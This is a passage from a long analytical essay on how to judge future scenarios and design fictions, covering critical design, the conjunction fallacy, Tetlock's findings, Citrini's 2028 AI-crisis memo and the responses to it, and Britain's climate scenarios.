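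| Studio teaching | Does the discussion help the maker to go further? | The designer hears that joke bills are a cliché and tries a harder idea |
| Research on people | How much do people's reactions, or their own stories, reveal about their hopes and fears? | Householders explain why they would report a factory but not a neighbour |
| Product design | Does it give designers specific guidance? | The billing team sees that it needs an appeals process |
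| Thought experiment | Does it bring out people's beliefs about what is possible or desirable, so that they can examine them? | Readers notice that they had assumed water must have a price |

Baumer and colleagues also mention fiction made as entertainment or corporate publicity, and leave both to film and media critics. They deliberately offer no checklist. For fictions that put the story first, they reject plausibility as a test, although it tops most scenario planners' lists. They still expect such stories to have consistent causes and believable characters.

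The reviews are caricatures, so they show how the confusion could arise but not how often it does. The approach also lets authors change a work's purpose after it fails. If a fictional water bill starts no debate, its designer can call it a thought experiment, and if it reveals no hidden beliefs, a teaching exercise. Authors could prevent this by stating the purpose before anyone sees the work. Whether a set of separate tests is the best anyone can do is a separate dispute.

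### Fictions as thought experiments

Blythe and Encinas argue that design fiction as a whole can count as thought experiment, like those in physics and ethics. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is a famous case of learning something by imagination alone. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both cannot be true, so the assumption that heavy stones fall faster must be wrong.

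The water bill contains no such contradiction, but it can expose a conflict between two of a reader's own beliefs. Someone who thinks people should report leaks but despises informers has to work out how the two differ. Baumer and colleagues cite the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who argues that picturing a scene can give people new beliefs in a way that resembles observation more than inference, and that such beliefs are sometimes reliable enough to count as justified. They add that nobody should build a bridge based on a story about one. They trust the method more with social questions, because people's stories and expectations are part of what the researcher is studying. A reader's unease about the informers' rebate is therefore decent evidence of how that reader would feel about a real one, though it shows little about how much water the rebate would save.

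A designer can also learn from what is hard to put into a fiction. A stricter tariff is quick to write into a water bill, which already has room for prices, penalties and discounts. But if neighbours in a district share water by custom and nobody measures it, there is nothing to print, and putting the custom on a bill turns it into another discount. Company reports and promotional videos have similar limits, because they work best for futures whose benefits an institution can count. Organisations may therefore pass over some futures that nobody has argued against, simply because they don't fit the usual documents.

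### Whether anyone was provoked

The rudest of the five imaginary reviewers has the best argument, complaining that the authors claim to "open up" a space without showing that anyone entered it. The reviewer adds, "It's not clear who it's supposed to provoke." Dunne and Raby themselves wonder whether anyone should measure critical design at all, since it does not claim to be a science or the most effective way of raising issues. This is candid, but designers can't justify their work by an effect they decline to look for.

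The designer could easily test whether the water bill prompts questions by sending it to 100 households in the district and sending a plain notice listing the same charges to another 100. A week later, an interviewer who did not know which document each household had received would ask what it would want to know before the company changed its prices. If the households with the bill raised no more questions than the others, making the bill was not worth the effort.

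Another problem is who sees the work. Baumer and colleagues note that critical designs usually appear in seminar rooms and art galleries, where critics say they reach people who already agree with them. Baumer and colleagues also quote the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who scorned the idea that a duped public is waiting for somebody to tell it the facts.

Some designers have reached far more people. In 2002 James Auger and Jimmy Loizeau presented the Audio Tooth Implant, a telephone that fits inside a tooth, using a model tooth that contained a computer chip. *Wired* and *The Sun* reported on it. But Jensen and Vistisen think the presentation was so persuasive that it came close to cheating the public. People who believe the phone exists may well discuss whether to get one, but they have not agreed to take part in a thought experiment, and they may feel tricked when they learn that it is not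 real.

Auger and Loizeau later designed a set of domestic robots that would run on insects and rodents, including a clock powered by the flies it caught. Dunne and Raby call the project "extremely successful" because people debated it online, in the press and on television, but they don't report what anyone said. Attention alone is weak evidence that a fiction made people think more carefully, since a widely shared one can move financial markets without doing so.

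*Material Speculation* (Wakkary, Odom and colleagues, 2015) proposes moving this work out of the gallery by studying real, specially made objects in everyday settings, where people can live with them. After a month of using a shower with a surcharge, a household would know more about it than a gallery visitor who had glanced at a bill on the wall. But the designer would have to build every shower, so few people would have the experience.

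### Who gets to imagine

The drought district's other fiction, the page about a girl queuing at a standpipe with her grandmother's bucket, is set in 2041, but many children already queue for water. A gallery visitor in a rich city might see a chilling future in the scene, while someone who grew up carrying water would see an ordinary morning. In 2014 the design researchers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira criticised speculative design for presenting as a future dystopia what many people already live with.

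One of Baumer and colleagues' imaginary reviewers makes a similar complaint, that critical design can be an expression of "first world problems", and suspects the designers of voicing their own fear of losing a privileged position. The same reviewer wants to reject the paper merely because it cites mostly white men, and Baumer and colleagues call the reviewer's position "highly debatable". One can disagree with the reviewer about the references and still accept the complaint. A fiction that presents existing conditions as the future misleads its audience about the world. It also fails by the designers' own standard, because viewers ask how to prevent the queue when they could be asking why anyone puts up with it today. Dunne and Raby's question about who decides what is preferable applies to designers as well as to governments and industry.

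One reply is that designers can let other people do the imagining. Baumer and colleagues describe a study in which Aloha Ambe and others asked older amateur writers for short stories about technologies that sense and track people. The researchers read the stories to learn about the writers' hopes and worries, so they didn't expect great literature.

In *Situated*, Cuciurean-Zapan (2017) describes a workshop on virtual and augmented reality whose organisers gave designers and activists the elements of a fiction. The participants reshaped the technology around their own lives and work. They proposed time limits and special rooms to help people control how long they spent using it. They also imagined starting a virtual meeting by moulding a body from something like clay, so that nobody had to enter with a gender. Cuciurean-Zapan also recommends basing fictions on fieldwork and using them to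 choose whom to study next.

People who make a fiction may also learn more than people who look at it. Burdick's *Designing Futures From the Inside* describes how the makers of one story developed its world, characters, plot and props together, and so came to experience the future "from the inside". If that is typical, a designer who wants a community to learn something should invite its members to help make the fiction instead of inviting them to the exhibition.

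Participation answers only part of the criticism. Someone at a workshop could at least tell the designer that the imagined future had already happened to them. But organisers usually choose the technology and write the prompts, so a group that would prefer to do without virtual reality may have no way to say so. Keen writers and activists are also not typical of everyone affected. And imagining a future gives people no power over it, so the water company could hold ten workshops and still send out the bill.

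### The complaint that there is too much critique

Jensen and Vistisen make the opposite objection, that academics have turned design fiction mainly into a tool for criticism, although neither Sterling nor Bleecker originally limited it to that. In their view, designers keep asking whether people want a certain future but seldom ask what might work. They propose more "strategic" design fiction, in which an organisation shows a product it might make, set in a world very close to the present. Future users can then respond before anyone pays for an expensive prototype. Since the organisation could carry out the idea, it has a duty to explain why this future might be preferable and leave people room to criticise it.

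The complaint is reasonable, since after several sinister water bills the drought district's residents might learn more from one they could imagine accepting. Dunne and Raby agree in part. They think criticising faults that everyone already understands is pointless, and they say that all good critical design offers an alternative. But a company that hopes to sell a product has a motive to leave out its drawbacks. Dunne and Raby complain that technology companies' videos usually show "perfect worlds for perfect people", and Brown and colleagues warn that design fiction without critique becomes corporate publicity. Two useful checks on a company's fiction are whether it includes anyone for whom the product goes wrong and whether the audience's objections could still change the company's plans.

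### How a provocation can fail

Dunne and Raby argue that a critical design fails if it fits too comfortably into either the present world or the imagined one. If it is too strange, people dismiss it as art, and if it is too normal, they absorb it without noticing. Obvious parody also weakens it, because the audience sees the joke and stops thinking. Dunne and Raby also avoid preaching, because they want viewers to make up their own minds.

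A fiction can affect people strongly without making them question the future it shows. Bleecker (2025) observes that dystopian science fiction has become an accidental design manual. People copy the seductive screens of *Minority Report*, a film about a police force that arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed, and forget the warning. If the water company's director read the bill and introduced payments for informers, the designer would have made the future worse. Dunne and Raby also concede that fictional products could make people more willing to accept biotechnology simply by getting them used to it. They believe the benefits far outweigh this risk, but offer no evidence.

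The fiction has still worked if a reader thinks hard about the bill and decides that the surcharge is fair, because that reader has examined the future before accepting it. Designers who count only rejection as success want people to agree with them rather than ask questions.

Before posting the bill, its designer could write down who should read it, which assumption they should question, and what result would count as failure. The readers might be the district's householders, and the assumption might be that saving water mainly means policing homes. The bill would have failed if, a week later, the householders all remembered the sprinkler but nobody had asked how much water the food-processing plant uses.

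## Whether vivid detail helps people think or misleads them

The designer of the fictional 2041 water bill included a rebate for reporting a neighbour's sprinkler because it makes householders picture their own street. A plain list of charges would be easier to ignore. But the vivid detail that makes a future easier to grasp can also make it seem more likely than it is.

Detail in a scenario can be scenery, like the grandmother's enamel bucket in the story about the standpipe, or causal, like the river that supplies both water companies in the flat drought account. Experiments suggest that causal detail, not just scenery, misleads people.

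### What the experiments found

A dry winter with a strike at the water company can't be more likely than a dry winter, because every winter with both is also a dry winter. Judging it more likely is called the conjunction fallacy, which *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated in many settings.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller" because feminism fit the description. When they called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right.

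They also tested forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. Students in Canada had answered similar questions that April. The average estimates were as follows:

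| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

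The forecasters gave the longer diplomatic story, which added "a Russian invasion of Poland", more than three times the probability of the shorter one. Yet the invasion was stated only as a cause, with no descriptive detail, and Kahn wanted scenarios to include causes of this kind.

Another problem shows how much the causal link matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% in another version, where the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man whose age did not help to explain the heart attack.

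One weakness of the forecasting results is that each person saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a possible cause of a diplomatic break that the others had not considered. If so, their higher figure could be reasonable, and the others should have allowed for Poland without a reminder. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Nor does the outcome, because Russia did not invade Poland in 1983 and the superpowers did not break off relations, which was the most likely result under either estimate.

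A betting game leaves less room for this defence, because every student saw all the options. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it look more like the die.

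### More scenarios, more than 100%

Scenario planners might answer that they write several contrasting stories so that no single one dominates. Philip Tetlock tested this in research for the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the wider project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare experts' predictions with what happened. In the scenario experiments, experts estimated the probabilities of different futures for a country. The futures covered every possibility and no two could happen together, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After working through scenarios leading to the different futures, the experts raised their estimates, and the total exceeded 100%.

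The same thing could easily happen in the drought district's workshop. Suppose its members first give each of the four futures a 25% chance. Four teams then spend the afternoon working out how their own future could come about, and they return with estimates of 40%, 30%, 35% and 35%. Each team has found good reasons to take its future more seriously, but the estimates now add up to 140%.

This complicates the case for writing several scenarios. Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after working with them, which was probably an improvement. But a group can become more open-minded about what might happen while getting worse at judging how likely any of it is. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating a probability.

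### The case for a future people can picture

Banks and governments have many detailed models of climate change, but often do little with them. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly a problem of imagination. People imagine the future using many of the same mental processes they use to remember the past, recombining pieces of experience into new events. A table of temperatures for 2070 gives them few pieces to work with. A bank's managers can follow and question a scenario in which a flood closes a particular branch, cuts the value of the houses securing its loans and leaves borrowers unable to pay.

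Pendleton and colleagues use "simulational fluency" to mean how easily somebody can put together an uncertain future, in order and with its causes, and hold it in mind long enough to inspect it and compare it with others. They distinguish it from vividness, which is sensory richness. A reader can run through the table of the hospital's fuel supply hour by hour and try changing a step, so the table is fluent without being vivid. The scene with the nurse is vivid, but a reader who tries to continue it can't tell when the tanker will come.

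They built their framework from earlier research, without running an experiment of their own, and they present its main connections, including the influence of fluency on what decision-makers find plausible, as proposals for others to test. In one of the experiments they draw on, people who imagined living through the effects of climate change saw the risk as greater and behaved in more environmentally friendly ways. That change is an improvement only if those people had underestimated the risk before, and the exercise might have had the same effect on people who already overestimated it.

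Pendleton and colleagues accept that "vividness and truth are different properties", and cite findings that absorption in a story can change beliefs and that statements seem truer when they are easy to process. They therefore recommend that authors mark which details are only illustrative, separate evidence from what they invented to complete the story, and show other scenes and orders of events.

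They also warn against assuming that numbers are safer. A model with many decimal places can imply knowledge that nobody has, and adding figures to a weak story makes it look controlled without improving anyone's understanding.

Their argument supports putting events in order and showing what caused them more than it supports describing scenery. This is compatible with the experiments, but it leaves scenario authors with a problem. A clear cause helps readers understand how an event could happen, but it also makes the event seem more likely. Authors can't keep the first effect and remove the second by writing more plainly, so readers need to judge the likelihood separately.

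### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment in the United States has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface.

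In the scenario, the trouble begins when AI becomes so good at writing code that companies can threaten to build their own versions of programs they rent, which forces software firms to cut their prices. These firms lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. Their customers do the same, and a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its software licences. By 2027, AI agents also shop for people. They compare every delivery app and avoid card fees of 2–3%, which ruins businesses that relied on customers being too busy or bored to shop around.

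Office workers who lose their jobs spend less. In the memo, the best-paid tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. Companies respond to weaker sales by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Commentators in the story call the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

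Next, in 2027, software companies start to default on loans from private lenders, who had assumed that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. The lenders say their funds are safe because investors can't suddenly withdraw. But much of the money comes from life insurers the lenders own, and regulators force those insurers to raise capital or sell assets. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, people are asking whether American homeowners can repay $13 trillion of mortgages.

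The memo contains many vivid details. A friend of its writers has gone from earning $180,000 as a product manager to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Invented headlines, credited to real news agencies and government departments, report a major loan default and 487,000 new unemployment claims in a week. The friend and these exact figures are fictional, but the figures look like evidence.

### What the market's fall shows

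On the next trading day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 821.9 points, or 1.7%. Shares in Visa, Mastercard and delivery firms also fell, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

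Other events also contributed to the market's fall that day. President Trump was replacing tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, and investors did not know what would follow. Anthropic had also released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, one of the 30 companies in the Dow, sells computers and services for such systems, and its shares fell by 13.2%. The falls in the shares of companies the memo named are better evidence of its influence than the fall in the whole index, although some of those shares might have fallen anyway.

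The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares investors' alarm at a memo to the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners even though the broadcast included occasional reminders that it was a drama. Krugman notes that the memo contained no new facts and thinks it alarmed investors because they were already uneasy.

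That may be right, but investors can learn from a story that contains no new facts. An investor who had never noticed that card companies' profits depend on shoppers not looking for a cheaper way to pay might sensibly value those companies a little lower after reading it. We can't tell from the fall in prices whether sellers had understood this or were just frightened.

### The chain, link by link

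Two days after the memo appeared, Flight (2026) replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight and Krugman agree that the crisis would not happen as described, but they object to different parts of the scenario.

The memo's scenario depends on AI replacing office workers very quickly. Krugman thinks this is exaggerated but is open to persuasion, since video rental shops were common in 2005 and streaming wiped them out within a few years. Flight is more sceptical, noting that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before, while daily use of AI at work was stable. New technologies also tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The job and usage figures count against the memo's claim that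 layoffs had begun in early 2026, but they are weaker evidence against the main fall in hiring, which the memo places at the end of that year.

The memo also claims that the cycle of layoffs and AI spending has "no natural brake". Flight suggests that the price of computing power would act as one. Replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power, so its price would rise, and companies would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a person. The memo assumes that AI will keep getting cheaper. The outcome depends on whether chips and power stations can keep up with demand, and investors can investigate that without settling the rest of the story.

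The most disputed claim is that total spending would fall. Krugman accepts that people who lose their jobs will spend less, but expects AI to lower prices, which would leave everyone else with more to spend. Flight adds that owners would also spend their profits, reinvest them or pay them in tax.

The memo's figures help to test this. It describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million a year. Of that, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, who have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. The other $15 million stays with the company, which can cut its prices, invest the money or pay it to shareholders. Spending would fall by the whole $30 million only if nobody who gained this money spent any of it.

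Spending could still fall, though by less than that. Rich shareholders may save more of each extra dollar than a product manager would, and some of the money would go to chipmakers abroad (the memo describes Taiwan and South Korea prospering). Lichtenberg also reports a partial defence from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. That supports the memo's claim that workers can miss out on the gains from new technology, but not a collapse in spending, because output kept growing.

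Debt could make the losses matter more. Krugman grants that AI might cause a recession if the people and companies it harmed owed so much that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence that they owe that much. The memo describes this possibility at length. Its insurers are a shared dependency, like the river in the drought district. Lenders had described their money as patient, but it came largely from household savings held by insurers, which have to satisfy regulators. Krugman does not discuss the insurers. A regulator could check the dependency now by adding up how much software debt each life insurer holds.

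Finally, the memo's scenario depends on the government responding too slowly. Fortune (2026) objected that the scenario may overlook how well people and institutions adapt. According to the memo, the American government raises much of its money by taxing wages, so its income would fall just as more people needed help. The government does depend on those taxes, but the memo also mentions that it ran deficits of 15% during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government that can borrow that much doesn't have to wait for tax receipts. The danger is therefore that politicians can't agree on a response, which is much harder to check than a budget.

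### What the label excuses

Citrini's writers say their only aim was to model a possibility that others had neglected, and that the piece might leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. They end by stepping out of the story to remind readers that it is still February 2026 and to say they are certain some of what they described won't happen. City AM reports that they called the piece a "thought exercise".

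Calling the piece a scenario is a fair answer to anyone who treats the 10.2% unemployment rate as a forecast. It is a weaker answer to Krugman and Flight, because the claim that layoffs would reduce total spending is about how economies work. If that claim is false, a reader who believed it would have learned something untrue even though the piece is a scenario, like the hospital manager who worries about a payment rule that the supplier doesn't have.

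The writers could also have made the warning easier to keep in mind. It takes up one paragraph, while the invented headlines run through the whole memo. After each major step, they could have added a short note stating what evidence supported it and what they had made up. This would have spoiled the illusion but helped anyone deciding whether to sell.

At least one reader did learn something from the memo. A commenter who worked on AI at a large technology company thought that Citrini generally understood AI poorly, but valued one idea in the piece. A customer can get a lower price by convincing a supplier's salesperson that it might replace the software, even if it couldn't actually do so. The memo makes this point in a scene where a purchasing manager mentions talks with OpenAI and gets a 30% discount. The detail explains how the price falls, so removing it would lose part of the argument.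 One comment is weak evidence, but it describes the kind of learning that the dependency view requires.

By December 2026, only the opening of the memo's story could be checked against events. The memo dates its surge in unemployment claims to the third quarter of 2027, its crash to November 2027, and its 10.2% unemployment to June 2028. The opening is a weak test by itself because it describes a boom. High share prices and record profits in late 2026 would fit both the memo and its critics' views.

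Hiring is a better early test. In the memo, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in the autumn of 2026, and advertisements on the job site Indeed fall sharply in software, finance and consulting in November and December. Flight's figure for software engineers also came from Indeed, so readers can check both sides' expectations against the same source. However, a fall would support only the first part of the chain, and Krugman could accept it and still deny that a recession would follow.

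The memo frightened people, but it also explained what depended on what clearly enough for critics to say which connections they rejected. Economists and regulators need to judge whether those connections hold, and neither the friend in the Uber nor the fall in the Dow helps them do that.

### When the rehearsal becomes the evidence

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The companies expected such an event within 6 to 12 months and were hurrying to brief members of Congress. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) objects that news media treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. A company imagines an attack and rehearses for it, reporters write that serious people are worried, and readers take the worry as a reason to believe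 in the attack.

Lawson traces this pattern back through decades of security policy. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached 100 million Americans, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. RAND later borrowed the name for a series of exercises. A 1996 study imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. Lawson observes that now that the United States is at war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. Other exercises and films, such as *Cyber ShockWave* and *American Blackout*, imagined similar disasters.

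Lawson also suspects the motives of those who run such exercises. A company can use a frightening scenario as marketing, or to get the laws it wants. But Lawson accepts that organisations should prepare for events they can't predict.

A defender of the exercise could reply that it is useful even if the attack never comes. Hospital managers who rehearse a power cut may discover that their supplier won't deliver fuel without payment, which is worth knowing whatever causes the cut. A company with something to gain may also be right about the danger. The failure of Iran's cyberattacks is one case and shows little about attackers with better AI.

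This reply defends the exercises but not the reporting that Lawson criticises. An exercise can provide evidence about how well an organisation would cope with an attack, but not that an attack is coming, because its designers assumed the attack at the start. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the thousands of serious security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in real software. A member of Congress at one of these briefings could ask which weaknesses the exercise revealed, and what the company would know about the threat without the exercise.

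### Separating the detail from the content

The simplest check is to remove the vivid details and see what remains. If we take the grandmother's bucket and the man who sells his place out of the page about the girl at the standpipe, the only claim left is that people queue when the taps run dry. Citrini's memo would still contain a chain of claims about jobs, spending, debt and government that somebody can investigate, even without the friend, the headlines and the decimal places.

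An editor has to cut carefully, because some details that look decorative explain why events happen. The purchasing manager's discount is one of these, so it should stay. *Burdensome Details* suggests asking where each remaining detail came from. If a forecast says that China will start an arms race, its author should be able to explain why China. If the author has no reason, "some country" is more honest and more likely to be true.

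Removing the scenery won't make people's probabilities fit together, since the forecasters in Istanbul gave higher estimates when the question added only a bare cause. Readers can protect themselves better by estimating the outcome, by any route, before they read the story. Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to the question also help. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. These are the shares of students who gave the second group a higher figure than the first:

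| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A group could therefore imagine 100 versions of 2028 and write down how many contain a deep recession of any kind, then how many contain rapid job losses from AI, and finally how many contain both. The last number can't be larger than either of the others, and it is easier to see why when people count the futures.

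Another check is to write the opposite story with equal care. Here is an invented rival to Citrini's memo:

> June 30th, 2028. Unemployment came in at 3.9% this morning. A friend of ours lost her job as a product manager in 2026 and spent a frightening winter applying for others. That spring she and a former colleague began selling appointment software to dentists, a business that would once have needed a staff of forty. They have 212 customers, and last month they hired a receptionist.

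This example is not evidence about the economy, and the detail of the 212 customers is included only to make it sound real. But a reader who finds it about as convincing as the story of the Uber driver can see that the driver's story was also poor evidence.

The scenario's chain of causes also needs an opposite version, in which AI cuts companies' costs, competition forces them to lower their prices, and households spend the savings on things that other people are paid to make. Both chains begin with cheap software and layoffs, but they differ in what happens to the money that companies no longer pay in wages. An investor with a week for research should spend it studying where that money would go.

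Writing a second story carries the risk Tetlock found, because each story may make its own ending seem more likely. The group should therefore finish by checking that the probabilities it gives to all the endings add up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a later forecasting tournament that gave people less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the tournament's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment.

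Suppose the group gives Citrini's crisis a probability of 50%, the opposite story 60% and everything else 40%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 brings the total down from 150% to 100% and gives about 33%, 40% and 27%, but it assumes that the group exaggerated all three by the same proportion. The group would do better to go back to the estimates it made before anyone wrote a story and ask what it has learned since that justifies each change.

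## Whether any one of these tests is more fundamental than the others

An investor could apply all these tests to Citrini's memo and still not know whether it was a good scenario. Some people would praise the memo for setting out a chain of causes, while others would fault it for not attaching probabilities. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide which test matters most, and people who argue about that often mean different things by "matters most".

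### Three meanings of "more fundamental"

A bridge has to span a gap, or it isn't a bridge. People want bridges to be strong and wide because they want to get across, so the crossing explains why strength and width matter. If the engineer can't afford both, strength comes before width. Spanning, crossing and strength each have a claim to be the most fundamental thing about a bridge. A test of scenarios could likewise be fundamental in any of three senses:

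- Nothing counts as a scenario unless it passes the test.
- The test explains why the other tests matter.
- People should follow the test when it conflicts with the others.

The most fundamental test could be the one every scenario must meet, or the one that explains why the other tests matter. Possibility is the best candidate for a condition that every scenario must meet, since most definitions require it. But Fewer Baths, the dull story about falling demand, meets it easily, and some design researchers use deliberately silly inventions that don't. Better decisions are a more promising explanation of why anyone cares whether a scenario is consistent, relevant or clear about its causes.

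When the tests conflict, there is a strong case for putting the truth of a scenario's claims about the present first. If the hospital's fuel supplier already sends monthly invoices, the story of the unpaid tanker misleads readers, however clear and challenging it is. But a story can still be a scenario if one of its links is false, and it may be worthless even if they are all true. So a planner who calls possibility basic and a manager who calls decisions basic may not disagree, because they may mean different things by "basic".

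### Britain's climate scenarios

Between 1991 and 2002, Britain published four sets of national climate scenarios. Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, asked whether anyone could judge their success, and proposed three ways to do it:

- Predictive success: has the future turned out as the scenarios envisaged?
- Decision success: have people since made good decisions?
- Learning success: have the scenarios engaged people and helped them learn?

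Scenarios have a mixed record on prediction. Dessai and Hulme (2008), in *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, compared average conditions in 1961–1990 with those in 1978–2007. Central England had warmed faster than in most of the scenarios, especially in summer. For rainfall in England and Wales, the scenarios got the direction of change right for most of the period, though the result for summer was ambiguous. The two periods share 13 years, so this was an early check on scenarios meant for much later decades.

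A scenario that predicts inaccurately can lead to good decisions or bad ones. A water company that read in 1998 that summers would get warmer might have bought land for a reservoir. If summers then warmed faster than predicted, that purchase would look even wiser. Another company might have used the exact temperatures in the prediction to choose its pumps, and bought pumps that were too small.

Most respondents to a consultation by the UK Climate Impacts Programme, which worked with users on the government's behalf, had used the 2002 scenarios (UKCIP, 2006). This is some evidence that people used the scenarios, although those who had ignored them had less reason to respond. A scenario can't improve decisions if nobody uses it, but use alone doesn't show that the decisions were good.

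Learning is harder to place, because the people who make a scenario and the people who read it can learn different amounts. Hulme and Dessai distinguish scenarios as products, which may be valuable however they were made, from scenarios as processes, which may benefit the participants even if the result is poor. *Where next with global environmental scenarios?* (O'Neill, Pulver and colleagues, 2008) matches predictive and decision success to products and learning success to processes. It also describes a review of six scenario and assessment exercises. The modelling teams had learned a great deal by taking part but little from comparing the finished results, because they had put little time or money into the comparison.

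Which test seems most important also depends on whether a scenario's makers know who will use it. O'Neill and colleagues report Parson's argument that makers of global-change scenarios can't identify their users beforehand, so they can't involve them in the process and should improve the scenarios themselves. Wilkinson and Eidinow, by contrast, want scenario processes that involve many kinds of actor.

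### Four scenarios and six tests

Here are four invented scenarios for the drought district. The water company still plans only to repair its pipes, and wants no household to go without water for more than a day.

- Two Numbers: The plan is likely to fail if winter rain drops by more than a fifth and demand grows by more than a tenth. The chance of both by 2041 is about 8%.
- The Last Engineer: In 2029 the only engineer who can run the pumps by hand retires. In 2031 the control software fails on a Friday evening, and the taps stay dry until the supplier's staff return on Monday.
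- The Evening Auction: In 2041 households bid on their phones each evening for the next day's water. A screen in the market square lists the streets that lost.
- Free Seawater: By 2035 a new membrane makes desalination almost free, which the consultant who wrote the story calls 90% likely. Reservoirs become boating lakes.

Suppose that the membrane is a fantasy, that the managers believe in it anyway, and that the facts about the engineer are true.

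| Test | Two Numbers | The Last Engineer | The Evening Auction | Free Seawater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a checklist | Yes | Yes | No, managers find it absurd | Yes |
| Shows what depends on what, and where to act | No, it has no chain of events | Yes, the company can train a successor | No | No, the link is false |
| Shows when the plan misses its goal | Yes | Yes | No | No, nobody goes without water |
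| Changes how managers think | No, they already feared drought | Yes | No | Yes, for the worse |
| Answers to probability | Yes | No | No | Yes, anyone can score the 90% |
| Makes people question a future they are offered | No | No | Yes | No |

Readers could dispute some of the cells, but the columns would still differ. Counting passes doesn't help, because Two Numbers, a careful calculation, gets three, and so does Free Seawater, which would mislead the company. The Last Engineer gets the most passes, and the manager would probably choose it. But a council about to hold a public meeting on water prices might learn most from The Evening Auction, which passes only one test.

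Free Seawater also shows why a story has to be judged on content as well as form. The consultant supplied a number, so readers can check the forecast in 2035, but by then the company may have cancelled its repairs. A stricter forecaster would ask about the consultant's earlier forecasts before passing the story.

### How each camp explains the others

Nearly everyone in the debate would value the discovery about the engineer, but for different reasons. Kahn would have seen a dependency and a point where somebody could act. Lempert could call it a condition under which the plan fails. Wack would have valued it for changing the director's picture of where danger comes from. A forecaster would say it corrected an estimate of how likely dry taps are. A reviewer with a checklist could tick "relevant" and "challenging". Dunne and Raby might hope it made residents ask who had decided to let a public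 service rely on one employee and a software firm.

Each camp can therefore treat the other tests as means to its own end. Forecasters can say that causal chains matter because they improve probabilities, and that plausibility is a crude probability. Wack's followers can reply that probabilities matter when they change minds, as the 30% estimates did in the argument about the three miracles. Critical designers can accept both points and add that both assume somebody has already chosen the goal. Since every camp can do this, doing it is no evidence that a camp's own test is more fundamental.

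The camps are easier to compare in a case where the supposed means and end don't occur together. Suppose the director had never considered a software failure, and so in effect gave it no chance, when a good estimate is 10%. After reading The Last Engineer, the director puts it at 60% and spends £2,000 on training a second engineer. If an outage would cost £500,000, the training is worth buying whether the probability is 10% or 60%. The director's error has grown from 10 percentage points to 50, but the decision has improved.

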